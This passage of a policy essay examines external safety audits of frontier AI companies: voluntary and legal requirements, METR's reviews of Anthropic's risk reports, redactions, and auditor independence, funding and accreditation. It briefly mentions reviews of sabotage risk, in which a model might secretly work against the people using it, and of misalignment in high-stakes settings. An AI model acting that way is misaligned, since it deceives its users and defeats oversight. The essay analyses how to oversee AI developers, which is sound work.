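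The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring outside checks. Brundage and colleagues write that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, at least when they can find qualified assessors. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by January 2026.

The exception for a shortage of assessors is understandable, because a rule that nobody can follow would only delay releases or encourage shallow evaluations. But it gives developers little reason to help increase the number of assessors. The Code also requires less than a frontier AI audit, because an outsider can evaluate a model without examining how the company makes decisions.

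US state laws mostly rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. New York has passed a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards and generally require only that a company have some safety policy. An auditor could check whether the company follows that policy but would have little legal basis for calling it too weak.

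Congress has considered going further with the FRONTIER Act. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. An auditor who arrives after an accident can't easily reconstruct why managers approved a release if nobody wrote down the reasons.

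Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start". In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had welcomed the accord as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility". Axios reported in December that Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

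Sacks has a point about costs. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so a mandate would change less for Anthropic than for a new competitor, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit is a bigger burden for a small company. A law could address much of this by applying only to the most advanced developers or by requiring a lower level of assurance from smaller ones. Voluntary audits also wouldn't necessarily be more independent. Under the accord, the companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors, which gives them more control than a law that set both would.

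### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some outside reviews have gone beyond testing a model. With Anthropic's cooperation, the non-profit METR has repeatedly reviewed the company's "risk reports", in which Anthropic makes its case about how dangerous its models are.

The 2025 pilot examined the risk of sabotage, in which a model might secretly work against the people using it. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR reviewed Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of its safeguards. METR (2025) reported that the process led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review, and judged the cuts to the public version justified on balance. Anthropic (2025) said the report's team largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, though it did not accept every concern. The team saw many ways to improve both the report and the company's safeguards,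 and listed some in an appendix.

Revising a review after the company has seen it can correct mistakes, but it can also let the company negotiate criticism away. METR later made such revisions easier to check by publishing both the original and updated versions of a 2026 review, with an appendix on the differences.

That review concerned Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, which does not mean that the risk was high. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also used non-public evidence from its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from that report's public version, a draft of an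 internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement. Anthropic gave METR much more information for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

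| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models acting against human intentions in high-stakes settings | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the resulting risks |
| Access | The internal version of the risk report | The private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication and remove any part | To remove non-public information |
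| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was over how to describe an uncertain number. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested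 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. METR used Anthropic's own figures, so its calculation still isn't an independent measurement.

The effect of these reviews on documents is easier to see than any effect on model safety. The terms of review also improved in 2026, when METR gained the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic gave METR more access in the autumn, a few months after METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's work. This is encouraging, but a company that volunteers for repeated reviews probably tolerates criticism better than most.

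METR has reviewed other companies too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

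Financial auditing has dealt with similar conflicts of interest for much longer. The standard cautionary example is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other work auditors could do for companies they audited and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

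| | Financial audit of a US listed company | Safety audit under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, every year | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | An independent committee of the board | The company, with no rule on who decides |
| Who pays? | The company | Presumably the company |
| What does the auditor check against? | Shared accounting rules | No shared standard yet |
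| Who sees the result? | Investors and the public | The board committee; no duty to publish |
| Who checks the auditor? | The PCAOB | Nobody named |

The accord's board committee resembles the one that oversees a financial audit. If the committee also chose the auditor, the auditor would be more independent, because the managers who decide on releases could not seek out a lenient one. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, can also request an external review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

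Payment is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee must not depend on its findings, but an auditor that wants next year's contract may still soften those findings. Other professions worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and charged them all the same would get almost 17% of its income from each. To reduce each signatory's share to 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its income elsewhere.

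Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But insurers care mainly about the losses they cover, and may refuse to cover the worst disasters. A regulator could also collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors, which would stop companies from choosing or directly rewarding their auditors. Cost need not be an obstacle, since an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be about 1/30,000 of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

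An auditor that takes no fee from a company is still not independent if the company can withdraw access. Assessors funded by charity need a developer's permission to see its next model, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Developers also control the conditions of assessments. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments rarely last more than a few weeks, that some companies change the model in the middle of a test, and that companies often won't commit to keeping the assessor's questions out of training. A legal right of access would protect assessors more than any rule about fees.

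The right to publish is a separate problem. Anthropic said it made the November cuts to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the cuts also prevent readers from judging whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

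Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but they can rely on the auditor's opinion partly because the PCAOB can inspect those papers and punish bad work. For AI, METR has to vouch for both its own conclusions and the fairness of the redactions. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and the importance of the missing material. These criteria are sensible, but a second body with access to the full evidence should apply them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation.

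### Would accredited auditors solve the problem?

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House Accord does not define who can carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent checks on their work.

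Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from such rules. Several people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. These interests are a reason to ask whether an accredited auditor would find more problems than an unaccredited one, but they don't make the argument wrong, and anyone can see the gaps in the accord.

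Accrediting auditors may well work for ordinary computer security, because they have established methods for checking passwords, access rights and backups. Brundage and colleagues consider the methods for protecting models against AI-specific attacks far less developed. They also say that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria, and that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability or an acceptable risk. Accreditation can't settle those disagreements. If governments required it immediately, they might favour large firms with certification experience over small groups that know more about how models fail.

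Mixed teams could help. Desai accepts that technical evaluators understand models, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and cites a new service that combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues would put one lead auditor in charge of specialists from different organisations, and would let people without accreditation do limited technical work.

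There are also few people to accredit. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues still thought the field could probably provide lower-level audits for most frontier developers, especially if it trained academics to help. The shortage is a good reason not to demand AAL-3 from everyone next year, but it does not justify six of the world's richest technology companies going without any outside audit.

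Many of the best-qualified people also used to work for the companies they would be auditing, and some still own shares in them. A former engineer with shares may know where the company is likely to cut corners, but could lose money if the audit reports it. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct shares in a company from leading its audit, though such a person could work on a narrow part of it after disclosing the shares. They suggest a similarly limited role for recent employees if a long waiting period would leave too few experts. The lead auditor would then have to understand the work well enough to notice if the former engineer had left something out.
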